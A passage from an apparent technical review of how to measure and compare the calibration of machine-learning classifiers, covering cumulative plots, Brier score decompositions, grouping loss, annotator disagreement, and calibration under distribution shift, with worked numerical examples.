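Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object that choosing a bandwidth involves the same trade-off as choosing a bin width, because a narrow one leaves more noise in the curve and a wide one blurs real variation. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the bandwidth automatically, but the trade-off remains. Blurring is a particular risk for confident models. If most answers have a confidence between 0.9 and 1, a bandwidth of 0.1 averages over nearly all of them, and the curve may not show a change in accuracy within that range.

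Smoothing also has practical drawbacks. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that memory limits made it necessary to reduce the test data to 5,000 predictions for the smoothed plot. The thickness of the curve in that plot shows how many predictions lie at each confidence, which replaces a separate histogram. A smooth curve can also make the estimate look more certain than it is. To show the noise, a researcher can simulate many records from a calibrated model, as for consistency bars, then smooth each one and shade the region the curves cover.

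### Adding up the errors

*Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) proposes a plot that needs neither bins nor a bandwidth. The researcher sorts the *n* answers by confidence, from lowest to highest, and keeps a running total of the differences between result and confidence:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - \hat{p}_i)$$

The plot shows *C<sub>k</sub>* against *k*/*n*, the share of answers counted so far. Its slope over any stretch is the accuracy minus the mean confidence of the answers in that stretch. The line is roughly flat for a calibrated model, slopes down for an overconfident one, and slopes up for an underconfident one.

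In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the model was calibrated at confidence 0.55 and overconfident by 0.05 at 0.75 and by 0.10 at 0.95. The line stays near zero for the first 200 answers, falls to −0.015 over the next 300, and ends at −0.065. The total drop equals the ECE of 0.065 because all the nonzero gaps have the same sign.

The plot also leads to a test of significance. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues take the largest distance of the line from zero and divide it by the standard error of the final total under perfect calibration:

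$$\sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)}$$

For a calibrated model and a large test set, the ratio averages about 1.25. In the example, *σ<sub>n</sub>* is about 0.011 and the ratio is 5.7, far more than chance would produce. If the test set had only 200 images, with the same proportions of right answers, the ECE would still be 0.065 but the ratio would be about 2.6. A calibrated model would reach a ratio that high about 2% of the time.

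A small calibration error can produce a large ratio when the sample is large. On the full ImageNet training set, the largest distance from zero was 0.033, which is over 110 times the standard error because there were more than a million images. For the night snakes alone, the distance was 0.081, more than twice as large, but the ratio was only 6.6. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues describe the effect on the full set as more modest than its significance suggests. The same plot also showed that the third of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.97 were well calibrated, which was hard to see in the binned diagrams.

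Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend cumulative plots as the standard but acknowledge that they are unconventional. Readers have to judge slopes instead of distances from a diagonal, and the horizontal axis shows an answer's rank instead of its confidence. The summary number can also miss miscalibration when a model alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence as confidence rises, because the line then moves down and up again without getting far from zero.

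### Estimating the error on held-out answers

The ECE and the CORP measure both use the same answers to fit a curve and to measure its distance from the diagonal, so noise in the curve counts as miscalibration. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses different answers for the two steps. It splits the test set into five parts and, for each part, uses the other four to fit a correction that estimates the model's true accuracy from its confidence. For the usual ECE, which uses absolute gaps, only the direction of the correction matters. If the correction lowers the confidence of a held-out answer, that answer contributes its confidence minus its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the correction raises the confidence, the answer contributes its result minus its confidence. The ECE estimate is the average of these contributions.

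Suppose the correction lowers a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of the held-out answers at that level are right. The right answers contribute −0.1 each and the wrong ones 0.9, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.10, which is the true gap. If 90% are right, the average is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, even though the correction mistakenly lowered the confidence. A poor correction can therefore make the estimate too low but not, on average, too high. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting.

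They tested the method on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that were fitted and evaluated on the same answers overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the held-out versions. Their default version's median estimate was 84% of the true value.

The held-out method's advantage is smaller for the calibration shown in most reliability diagrams, where an answer is either right or wrong. On two-class problems, the ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically as accurate as the default held-out version, and estimators that reused the same answers ranked models better. An estimate can be too high for every model and still rank them correctly. Berta and colleagues found the held-out method's clearest lead when they measured calibration across the whole vector of class probabilities.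 They caution that the classifiers in their benchmark may be miscalibrated in different ways from models for other types of data, so the results may not carry over to networks tested on shifted photographs.

### Testing the difference between two methods

When two methods are compared, the bands around each curve do not show whether the difference between the curves is noise. *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, the manual for the CORP software, describes how to combine diagrams based on the same observations, but their bands can overlap even when one method is reliably better calibrated. This is because both methods are tested on the same difficult photographs, so much of the noise is common to both and cancels in the difference.

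A paired bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two methods' ECEs when both are tested on the same inputs. Suppose a plain network has an ECE of 0.08 on 1,000 shifted photographs, and an ensemble has an ECE of 0.06 on the same ones. For each photograph, the researcher records both methods' confidences and whether each answer was right. She then draws 1,000 photographs at random with replacement, keeping the two methods' results for each photograph together. She calculates both ECEs on the new set, using the same binning rule, and subtracts the ensemble's from the plain network's. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. An interval from 0.005 to 0.035 would favor the ensemble, while one from −0.01 to 0.05 would include zero and so would not establish which method has the lower ECE.

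Pairing can make the test much more sensitive. If each ECE has a standard error of 0.01 and the two estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.014. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, that standard error falls to about 0.006. Bootstrapping the two methods separately would lose this gain.

Roelofs and colleagues note that resampling can estimate the variance of a calibration measure but not its bias, and the bias need not cancel between methods. Suppose two methods are perfectly calibrated and have 100 predictions in each bin, but one has confidences around 0.6 and the other around 0.95. Noise alone gives the first an ECE of about 0.04 and the second about 0.017. A paired bootstrap could find this difference significant and favor the method with the higher confidence. The simulation behind consistency bars can estimate the average ECE that each method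 would have if it were calibrated. If these averages differ by about as much as the measured ECEs, the comparison provides little evidence about calibration.

If the test set contains several distorted versions of each photograph, the researcher also has to resample by photograph, keeping all versions of each one together. Even then, the interval applies only to the two trained networks she tested. Retraining with either method from different random weights would give a different network with a different ECE, so a claim about the methods in general needs several training runs of each.

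## Can two methods be ranked by how close they lie to the diagonal?

Papers that compare uncertainty methods often draw several reliability diagrams on the same axes. Suppose a plain network's curve falls below the diagonal at confidences above 0.8, while an ensemble's curve stays close to it. The diagram shows that the plain network is overconfident in its most confident answers and that the ensemble has the smaller error there, whereas an ECE gives only the size of the error.

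Ranking methods by how close their curves lie to the diagonal can be misleading, even when the test set is so large that noise plays no part. This is because a method's curve can lie exactly on the diagonal even if its confidence scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

### Two methods with the same accuracy

Suppose methods A and B classify the same 1,000 photographs, and each gets 700 right. Method A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Method B gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of these are right. It gives the other 500 a confidence of 0.45, and 50% of these are right.

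A's diagram is a single point on the diagonal, so its ECE is 0. B's diagram has one point 0.05 below the diagonal and another 0.05 above it, so its ECE is 0.05. A is therefore the better method if judged by closeness to the diagonal.

B is more useful in practice, though. Suppose a human review costs 1 unit and a wrong automatic answer costs 5, so review is cheaper when confidence is below 0.8. With A, all 1,000 photographs go to review, which costs 1,000 units. With B, 500 go to review and the other 500 are answered automatically with 50 errors, so the total is 500 + 250 = 750 units.

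The Brier score reflects this advantage. For each answer, it takes the squared difference between the confidence *p̂<sub>i</sub>* and the result *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then averages over all *n* answers:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

For A, this is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. For B, the confident half averages 0.0925 and the other half 0.2525, which gives 0.1725 overall. Lower is better, so B ranks above A.

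The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasting an event's true probability gets a better average score than forecasting any other number. The ECE lacks this property. Method A gets a perfect ECE by using its overall accuracy as the confidence for every photograph, however easy or hard.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose *n<sub>j</sub>* of the answers have confidence *c<sub>j</sub>*, a share *a<sub>j</sub>* of them are right, and the overall accuracy is *a*. Then

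$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(c_j - a_j)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(a_j - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence lies from the overall accuracy, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

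For B, reliability is 0.05² = 0.0025, because both points are 0.05 from the diagonal. Resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, because the accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 are both 0.2 from 0.7. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.0025 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.1725 |

B gains sixteen times as much from resolution as it loses from miscalibration. On a diagram, resolution appears as the vertical spread of the points, weighted by the histogram counts.

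The split is exact when the answers share a limited set of confidence values, as they do here, and approximate when a researcher groups continuous confidences into bins. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general split into a calibration part and a "refinement" part. For the Brier score, refinement equals uncertainty minus resolution.

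The rain forecasts for Niamey show the same pattern in real data. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* compares the Logistic forecast with a statistically corrected version of the European weather ensemble. Their miscalibration is almost identical, at 0.017 and 0.018, but their Brier scores are 0.206 and 0.232. The difference in Brier score comes from resolution, which is 0.056 for Logistic and 0.030 for the corrected ensemble. The uncorrected ensemble is the worst calibrated of the forecasts, yet it has higher resolution (0.044) than the corrected version. The data cover only one rainy season, so small differences between the forecasts mean little.

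Miscalibration is also easier to repair than low resolution. Changing B's confidences from 0.95 and 0.45 to 0.9 and 0.5 reduces its reliability term to zero and its Brier score to 0.17. Recalibration can't help A, because all 1,000 of its answers have a confidence of 0.7, and any rule that changes that confidence must change them all in the same way. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove more generally, in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, that recalibration can improve only the reliability term.

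They also point out that an average of calibrated models is generally not calibrated, which matters for judging ensembles. Suppose two networks for a two-class problem are each right 80% of the time, always with confidence 0.8, and their errors are independent. The networks agree on 68% of inputs and are right on 94% of those, but their average confidence there is still 0.8. On the other 32%, the average is 0.5 for each class, so the ensemble's prediction is a random guess. The ensemble's accuracy is 80%, the same as each network's, and its ECE is about 0.10 instead of 0. A ranking by closeness to the diagonal would therefore put the ensemble last, even though it has a lower (better) Brier score, 0.13 compared with 0.16 for either network alone.

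### A constant confidence that wins on ImageNet

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* tests Method A on a real network. The researchers took a popular vision transformer, a modern type of image classifier, and split the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 10,000 for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. They tried three standard corrections and a deliberately trivial one, which replaces every confidence with the network's average accuracy on the 10,000 photographs.

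| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | 24.13 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 27.51 |

All values are multiplied by 100. The Brier score here sums the squared differences over all 1,000 classes, so it runs from 0 to 2 before multiplication. The constant confidence has by far the lowest ECE and the highest Brier score. All four corrections reduce the ECE, but only temperature scaling also reduces the Brier score.

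The negative log-likelihood, another proper score, also gets worse with the constant confidence, rising from 65 to 145. Much of that rise occurs because the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, which leaves the correct class with almost none whenever the network is wrong. The Brier score is much less sensitive to this choice.

Accuracy would not have revealed the trick, because the network's answers are unchanged. The paper names several influential studies, including work on ensembles, that report only accuracy and variants of the ECE. It recommends that new studies always include a proper score, though it doesn't dispute the earlier findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

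### Differences hidden at one confidence

A's single point combines two kinds of photograph that B separates. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study grouping loss, the loss that such hidden differences cause. In their example, a calibrated model assigns a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer and, as calibration requires, 60% of them have it. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. The probability of 0.6 would then be far from the truth for everyone in the group.

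Grouping loss comes from a different split of the Brier score:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{reliability}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Here *E* is the average over inputs, *S* is the confidence, and *C* is the accuracy among all answers with that confidence. *Q* is the chance that the answer is right given the full input. The last two terms sum to uncertainty minus resolution.

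Suppose A and B choose the same labels, and the photographs differ only in which of B's two groups they belong to. *Q* is then 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the rest. The irreducible loss is 0.17 for both methods, and the grouping loss is 0.04 for A and zero for B. Adding each method's calibration loss gives the totals of 0.21 for A and 0.1725 for B.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a more extreme case, in which a model assigns everyone a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9 for half the population and 0.1 for the other half. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its grouping loss is 0.16, out of a total Brier score of 0.25. They interpret grouping loss as the information lost when a model reduces an input to a score. Recalibration uses only that score, so lowering the grouping loss requires a different one. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Murphy and Winkler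 with observing in 1977 that this kind of error can remain after calibration.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows *Q* for a single photograph. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by splitting each bin, as in a grouping diagram. They use half of the answers to choose the split from the network's internal features, and the other half to compare the groups' accuracies. They then correct for sampling noise and bin width. The full estimate uses more than two groups where there is enough data.

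They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On shifted inputs, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and the same effects appeared on artificially corrupted photographs. The curve for one network, ConvNeXt, lay close to the diagonal on ImageNet-R after recalibration, but the network was strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another. The groups seemed to differ in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition. A vision transformer with slightly higher accuracy had less grouping loss.

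A text experiment gave a similar result. The researchers trained a language model on five topics and asked it whether a given question belonged to a given topic. They found grouping loss on five new topics but no evidence of it on the familiar ones. Because the method gives only a lower bound, finding no grouping loss doesn't prove that there is none. Still, the result suggests that a good curve is a weaker guide to individual answers on shifted inputs than on familiar ones. The curve itself can also move if the mix of hidden groups changes.

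### When human labelers disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that every answer is either right or wrong. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that many tasks have no single correct label, and that calibration is the wrong target for those tasks. They use ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers usually take the majority vote as the correct label.

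A perfect model of the annotators predicts the exact share of votes for each label. If 60 of 100 annotators choose "implies", the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is much lower, so its ECE on the test pairs is 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, has an ECE of 0.14, which temperature scaling reduces to 0.03. Ranking by ECE therefore places the perfect model below RoBERTa, with or without temperature scaling.

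Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted probabilities with the annotators' votes on each sentence pair. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two, which is 0 for the perfect model. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's average only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of predictions that were far from the votes, but also the number that were very close to them. The data set exaggerates the problem, because its creators selected pairs on which earlier annotators were almost evenly divided.

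In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep the ECE but change the labels. They draw each input's label at random in proportion to the annotators' votes and average the ECE over 100 such draws. An answer with 60% of the votes then counts as right in about 60% of the draws, so the perfect model is calibrated again.

The choice of labels can reverse the ranking of two methods. In a simulation with three clusters of points, Tao and colleagues gave the middle cluster a 70/30 split between two labels. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority label reduced the usual ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label made the 70/30 cases look certain, so the fitted temperature was 0.62, which sharpened the probabilities. For one network on CIFAR-10 photographs with many human labels each, the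 fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full set of votes.

This remedy requires several annotators, at least for the test set, and it doesn't settle what a probability should mean. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) distinguish using probabilities to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong from using them to predict how people's judgments will divide. They consider both uses important but argue that one set of probabilities cannot serve both well. A 50/50 prediction could mean that people are evenly split or that the model does not know.

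The objection is weaker for the distorted photographs often used in tests on shifted inputs. Their labels come from the clear originals, so the correct answer stays fixed even if people can no longer agree on what they see. The objection is stronger for naturally ambiguous inputs, such as a skin lesion that dermatologists disagree about.

### When an ensemble expects to be miscalibrated

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, raises a different objection, which applies to ensembles and dropout. In a Bayesian reading, the networks in an ensemble are competing hypotheses, and the correct one is unknown. Suppose one network gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and another gives the same answers 0.5, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.7. Accuracy will be 90% if the first network is correct and 50% if the second is, so the ensemble's ECE will be 0.2 in both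 cases. On this view, a high ECE does not show that the ensemble's uncertainty estimate was wrong.

Gopal's alternative is to pick one of the ensemble's networks at random, generate labels from its probabilities, and calculate the ensemble's ECE on those labels. Repeating this gives the range of ECEs to expect given how much the networks disagree. Gopal applied the test to the CIFAR-10 ensembles and dropout networks of Ovadia and colleagues, after recalibrating them. As zoom blur became stronger, the ECE rose but stayed within the expected range. Under some other distortions, such as Gaussian noise, the ECE fell outside that range.

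The test is lenient. A method passes if its ECE falls anywhere between the lowest and highest simulated values, and that range is wide when the networks disagree widely. The test is also little help to a hospital with a fixed review threshold, which misses diagnoses when the ensemble is overconfident, even if disagreement among its networks could explain the error. Gopal accepts that low calibration error can still be a goal.

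### When the methods differ in accuracy

A and B were equally accurate, but real methods often are not. Rain forecasters all predict the same event, so they share one uncertainty term. In a top-label diagram, the event is that the method's own answer is right, so each method has its own uncertainty term.

If a method is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Suppose this is true of a plain network and an ensemble on blurred photographs, and both have a mean confidence of 0.80. If their accuracies are 0.65 and 0.72, their ECEs are 0.15 and 0.08. The ensemble's curve is closer to the diagonal on average because the ensemble classifies more photographs correctly. Its confidences may be no better than the plain network's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

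The Brier score for correctness has the same weakness. A method that is 95% accurate and always has confidence 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than B's 0.1725, although its resolution is zero. A method can even score well by being consistently wrong. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* constructs a model that always gives a wrong class slightly more probability than the others. With 1,000 classes, its confidence is about 0.001 and its accuracy is 0, so its ECE is about 0.001 and its Brier score for correctness is about 0.000001, both almost perfect. But its whole-vector Brier score is about 1, because the correct class always gets almost no probability.

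The whole-vector score is therefore the safer choice when accuracies differ. Its uncertainty term depends only on the test labels, so it is the same for every method tested on the same inputs. But the score improves with both better classification and better confidence estimates, so a good result doesn't show which improved. This problem affects comparisons between a plain network and an ensemble, but not those between a plain network and its temperature-scaled version, because those two predict the same classes.

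### What to report beside the diagram

The most important additions to the reliability diagrams are each method's accuracy and its whole-vector Brier score or negative log-likelihood. Each method also needs its own histogram of confidences. In the ImageNet experiment, isotonic regression looked better calibrated than histogram binning at confidences around 0.2, but histogram binning produced almost no confidences in that region. The same paper proposes a "calibration-sharpness diagram", which draws a band around the calibration curve that is wider where more of the error comes from causes other than miscalibration of the top answer.

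A paper can report resolution or the area under the ROC curve to compare how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for A and about 0.74 for B. Neither measure fully removes the effect of accuracy, because a more accurate method may avoid the easy mistakes and make only the ones that are hardest to detect.

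It also helps to show every score before and after recalibrating each method on the same held-out data. If a plain network with a fitted temperature matches an ensemble's Brier score, a single parameter may be enough to supply the ensemble's original advantage. A paired bootstrap on the difference in scores can check whether the ensemble stays ahead. If it does, recalibration alone does not explain its advantage.

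## Why does a calibrated model leave the diagonal when its inputs shift?

A model that is calibrated on data like its training set can be miscalibrated on shifted inputs, even though the model has not changed. This happens mainly because the kinds of input seen in training occur in new proportions, or because the features the model relies on no longer indicate the correct class.

### A change in the mix

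As with the earlier daytime and night photographs, accuracy at a given confidence depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a hospital's network gives 1,000 scans a confidence of 0.8. Half are of patients under 60 (group A) and half are of older patients (group B). The network is right on 90% of group A and 70% of group B, so its accuracy at this confidence is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.80$$

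and the point lies on the diagonal. A second hospital uses the same network, but only 10% of its scans at this confidence are from group A. The accuracy there is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.72$$

The point is now 0.08 below the diagonal, although accuracy within each group has not changed. At the first hospital, underconfidence on group A exactly canceled overconfidence on group B, but the second hospital has too little of group A for the two to cancel fully.

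The drop equals the change in group A's share (0.4) times the difference between the groups' accuracies (0.2). A new mix therefore moves the point only if answers with the same confidence differ in accuracy, a difference that grouping loss measures. If 90% of the scans came from group A, the point would move up to an accuracy of 0.88 and the network would be underconfident.

A network that gave group A a confidence of 0.9 and group B a confidence of 0.7 would be calibrated at both hospitals. The larger share of older patients would change its histogram but not its curve. Pampari and Ermon make the same point in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) about a classifier that has learned the true probability for every input. They also simulated a classifier that had not learned these probabilities. After they corrected it on familiar data, it was calibrated for familiar points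 with a predicted probability between 0.7 and 0.8, of which 70 to 80% were positive. Among shifted points in the same range, nearly 100% were positive. On the shifted data, the corrected classifier could be further from the diagonal than the uncorrected one.

### Features that stop pointing to the right class

A calibrated model can leave the diagonal when its inputs are unlike anything in the data on which it was calibrated. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs mainly by the texture of their fur. On clear photographs, its "dog" answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Heavy blur smooths the fur, and the network now labels many cats "dog", still with confidence 0.9. If 40 of 100 such answers are for cats, their accuracy is 60%.

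Confidence can stay high because the network calculates it from scores that depend on which features are present in the image, not on whether those features still indicate the same class as in training. Tomani and colleagues argue that a network cannot make reliable predictions for inputs with few or no training examples nearby. Blur may also weaken the features and lower confidence, but confidence may not fall as far as accuracy does.

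If a shift lowers a calibrated model's accuracy but doesn't lower its mean confidence by the same amount, the model cannot remain calibrated. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the calibration error is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If blur reduces accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60 but mean confidence only from 0.90 to 0.85, the error is at least 0.25.

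However, a model can be miscalibrated even when its mean confidence matches its overall accuracy. In another of their examples, half the answers have confidence 0.25 and half have 0.75. On familiar data, 25% of the first half and 75% of the second half are right. On the shifted data, the accuracies swap to 75% and 25%. Mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.5 before and after the shift, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

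### Why temperature scaling cannot foresee the shift

Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature, to labeled familiar data, so its value depends on how often the model is wrong on that data. Suppose a two-class network always scores its chosen class 4 higher than the other, which makes its confidence 0.98. If it is right on 90% of the held-out familiar photographs, the best temperature is about 1.8, which lowers the confidence to 0.9.

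On blurred photographs, the network still has a score difference of 4 but is right only 70% of the time. The temperature of 1.8 still gives a confidence of 0.9, which is now 0.2 too high. Calibration would require a temperature of about 4.7, but the clear photographs and their labels provide no way to find that value.

*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) traces the problem to the "difficulty" of the calibration set, meaning its ratio of wrong answers to right ones. Wrong answers add much more to the negative log-likelihood than right ones do (2.30 versus 0.11 at confidence 0.9), so a calibration set with more wrong answers favors a higher temperature.

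To test this, they took a 152-layer network and an ordinary ImageNet calibration set with a ratio of 0.27, and selected images from the set to make easier and harder calibration sets. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test photographs when the calibration set's ratio was close to 0.27 and worse when it was very different. Because the test photographs were not shifted, the experiment isolates the effect of difficulty, which they offer as a tentative explanation for failures under shift.

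An experiment by Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) fits this explanation. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, they moved networks from one style of image to another, such as from clip art to product photographs. Over nine such moves, the average ECE was 16.8% with a temperature fitted to the old style's labels and 6.2% with one fitted to the new style's labels. A single temperature could therefore have removed much of the error, but fitting it to the old style's labels gave the wrong value.

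At the second hospital, even the right temperature would only partly correct the miscalibration. If the network gives both groups of patients the same scores, they get the same confidence at any temperature. Lowering that confidence to 0.72 would put the point back on the diagonal but leave group A underconfident by 0.18 and group B overconfident by 0.02.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new data using only labeled data from the original distribution and unlabeled new inputs. Suppose all the new inputs are identical, and the model is right on either 25% or 75% of them. The unlabeled data look the same in both cases, so a method must assign the same confidence in both. That confidence will differ from the model's accuracy by at least 0.25 in one of them. To guarantee calibration without labels for the new data, a method therefore has to assume something about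 the shift.

### Estimating the shifted diagram without its labels

The usual assumption is covariate shift, in which each input keeps the same label probabilities. A researcher can then estimate the diagram for shifted inputs by weighting labeled familiar ones. Each familiar input *x* gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ in the shifted data}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ in the familiar data}}$$

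and the accuracy of each bin becomes a weighted average:

$$\text{acc}_w(B_m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_m} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i \in B_m} w_i}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same weights apply to the mean confidence and the histogram.

At the second hospital, group A's share is 0.1 instead of 0.5, so its weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Group B's weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The first hospital's 1,000 scans at confidence 0.8 include 450 right answers from group A and 350 from group B. The weighted accuracy is

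$$\frac{0.2 \times 450 + 1.8 \times 350}{0.2 \times 500 + 1.8 \times 500} = \frac{720}{1{,}000} = 0.72$$

which is the second hospital's true accuracy, found without any of its labels.

The estimate is noisier than an ordinary average of 1,000 answers because it depends mostly on group B. This loss of precision is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / (500 × 0.2² + 500 × 1.8²), or about 610. A consistency bar should therefore be about as long as one for 610 unweighted answers.

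In practice, nobody knows the probability of a particular scan or photograph, so researchers train a second classifier to tell familiar inputs from shifted ones. This training requires no class labels. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives an input a probability *c* of being shifted, the input's weight is *c*/(1 − *c*). A scan from group A has a one in six chance of coming from the second hospital, because the group makes up 50% of the first hospital's set and 10% of the second's. Its weight is (1/6)/(5/6) = 0.2, as before.

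Pampari and Ermon use weights to correct a model as well as to assess it. They prove that, under covariate shift, the weighted average loss on familiar data equals the average loss on shifted data, so a temperature fitted to the weighted data suits the shifted inputs. One test used two CIFAR-10 classes, with one class making up a fifth of the familiar photographs and four fifths of the shifted ones. The ECE on the shifted photographs was 0.124 with a temperature fitted without weights, 0.030 with one fitted with weights, and 0.027 with one fitted to the labels of shifted photographs. This was a favorable case because they knew the exact weights, having set the class proportions themselves.

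A change in class proportions is usually called label shift. It requires a different assumption, that the inputs within each class stay the same. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) weights each example by its class's new share divided by its old share. The method estimates these weights from unlabeled data and requires every class in the new data to appear in the familiar data.

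### When weighting fails

Weighting cannot help if the familiar and shifted inputs do not overlap. A set of clear photographs contains nothing like a heavily blurred one, so there is no labeled example to give more weight to. Afrin and Shihab ran into this problem with "judges", language models that estimate whether another model's answer is correct. They tried to transfer a judge's calibration from one kind of task to another, such as from mathematics to summarization. In the median case, a classifier could separate the two tasks' questions perfectly, a sign that the questions did not overlap.

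Every labeled question then looked about equally unlike the new task, so the weights were nearly equal. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, and weighting left the average Brier score unchanged at 0.362. A high effective sample size can therefore mean that the weights have no effect.

To create more overlap, Park and colleagues train the network's internal features so that a classifier can't easily distinguish familiar inputs from shifted ones, then calculate the weights from those features. Pampari and Ermon take a similar approach but warn that it only reduces the difference between the two sets. Overlapping features can also mislead. If a blurred cat has the same features as a clear dog, the dog's label provides no useful information about the cat.

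Poor weights can also make the correction fail. Suppose group B made up only 10 of the first hospital's 1,000 scans but 90% of the second hospital's. Each of the 10 scans would have a weight of 90, and the effective sample size would be about 12. Mislabeling one of them could move the estimated accuracy by 0.09. Pampari and Ermon also found that adding enough random noise to their exact weights made the weighted correction do worse than no correction.

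Wang and colleagues shrink extreme weights by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which they fit jointly with the temperature. With a power of 0.5, a weight of 90 becomes about 9.5. This makes the estimate steadier, but it then describes a distribution between the familiar data and the shifted data.

The last cause of failure is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose the second hospital follows a different standard for diagnosing older patients, and the network is right on only 50% of group B there. The true accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, but the weighted estimate is still 0.72.

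Afrin and Shihab tested both situations with simulated labels for real judge scores. When the mix changed strongly but the relation stayed the same, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. When the relation was reversed, the Brier score was 0.314 with or without exact weights. A change in the relation cannot be detected from unlabeled inputs, but it can often be detected from a small labeled sample. With 100 labeled scans from the second hospital at confidence 0.8, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 0.05, small enough to distinguish an accuracy of 0.54 from 0.72.

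### Pooling mild and severe shifts

Researchers often test a model at several strengths of distortion and combine the results in one diagram. Suppose half of the answers with confidence 0.8 are for slightly blurred photographs, and the model gets 90% of these right. The other half are for heavily blurred photographs, and it gets 70% right. The pooled accuracy is 0.8, so the point lies on the diagonal even though the model is underconfident under mild blur and overconfident under severe blur.

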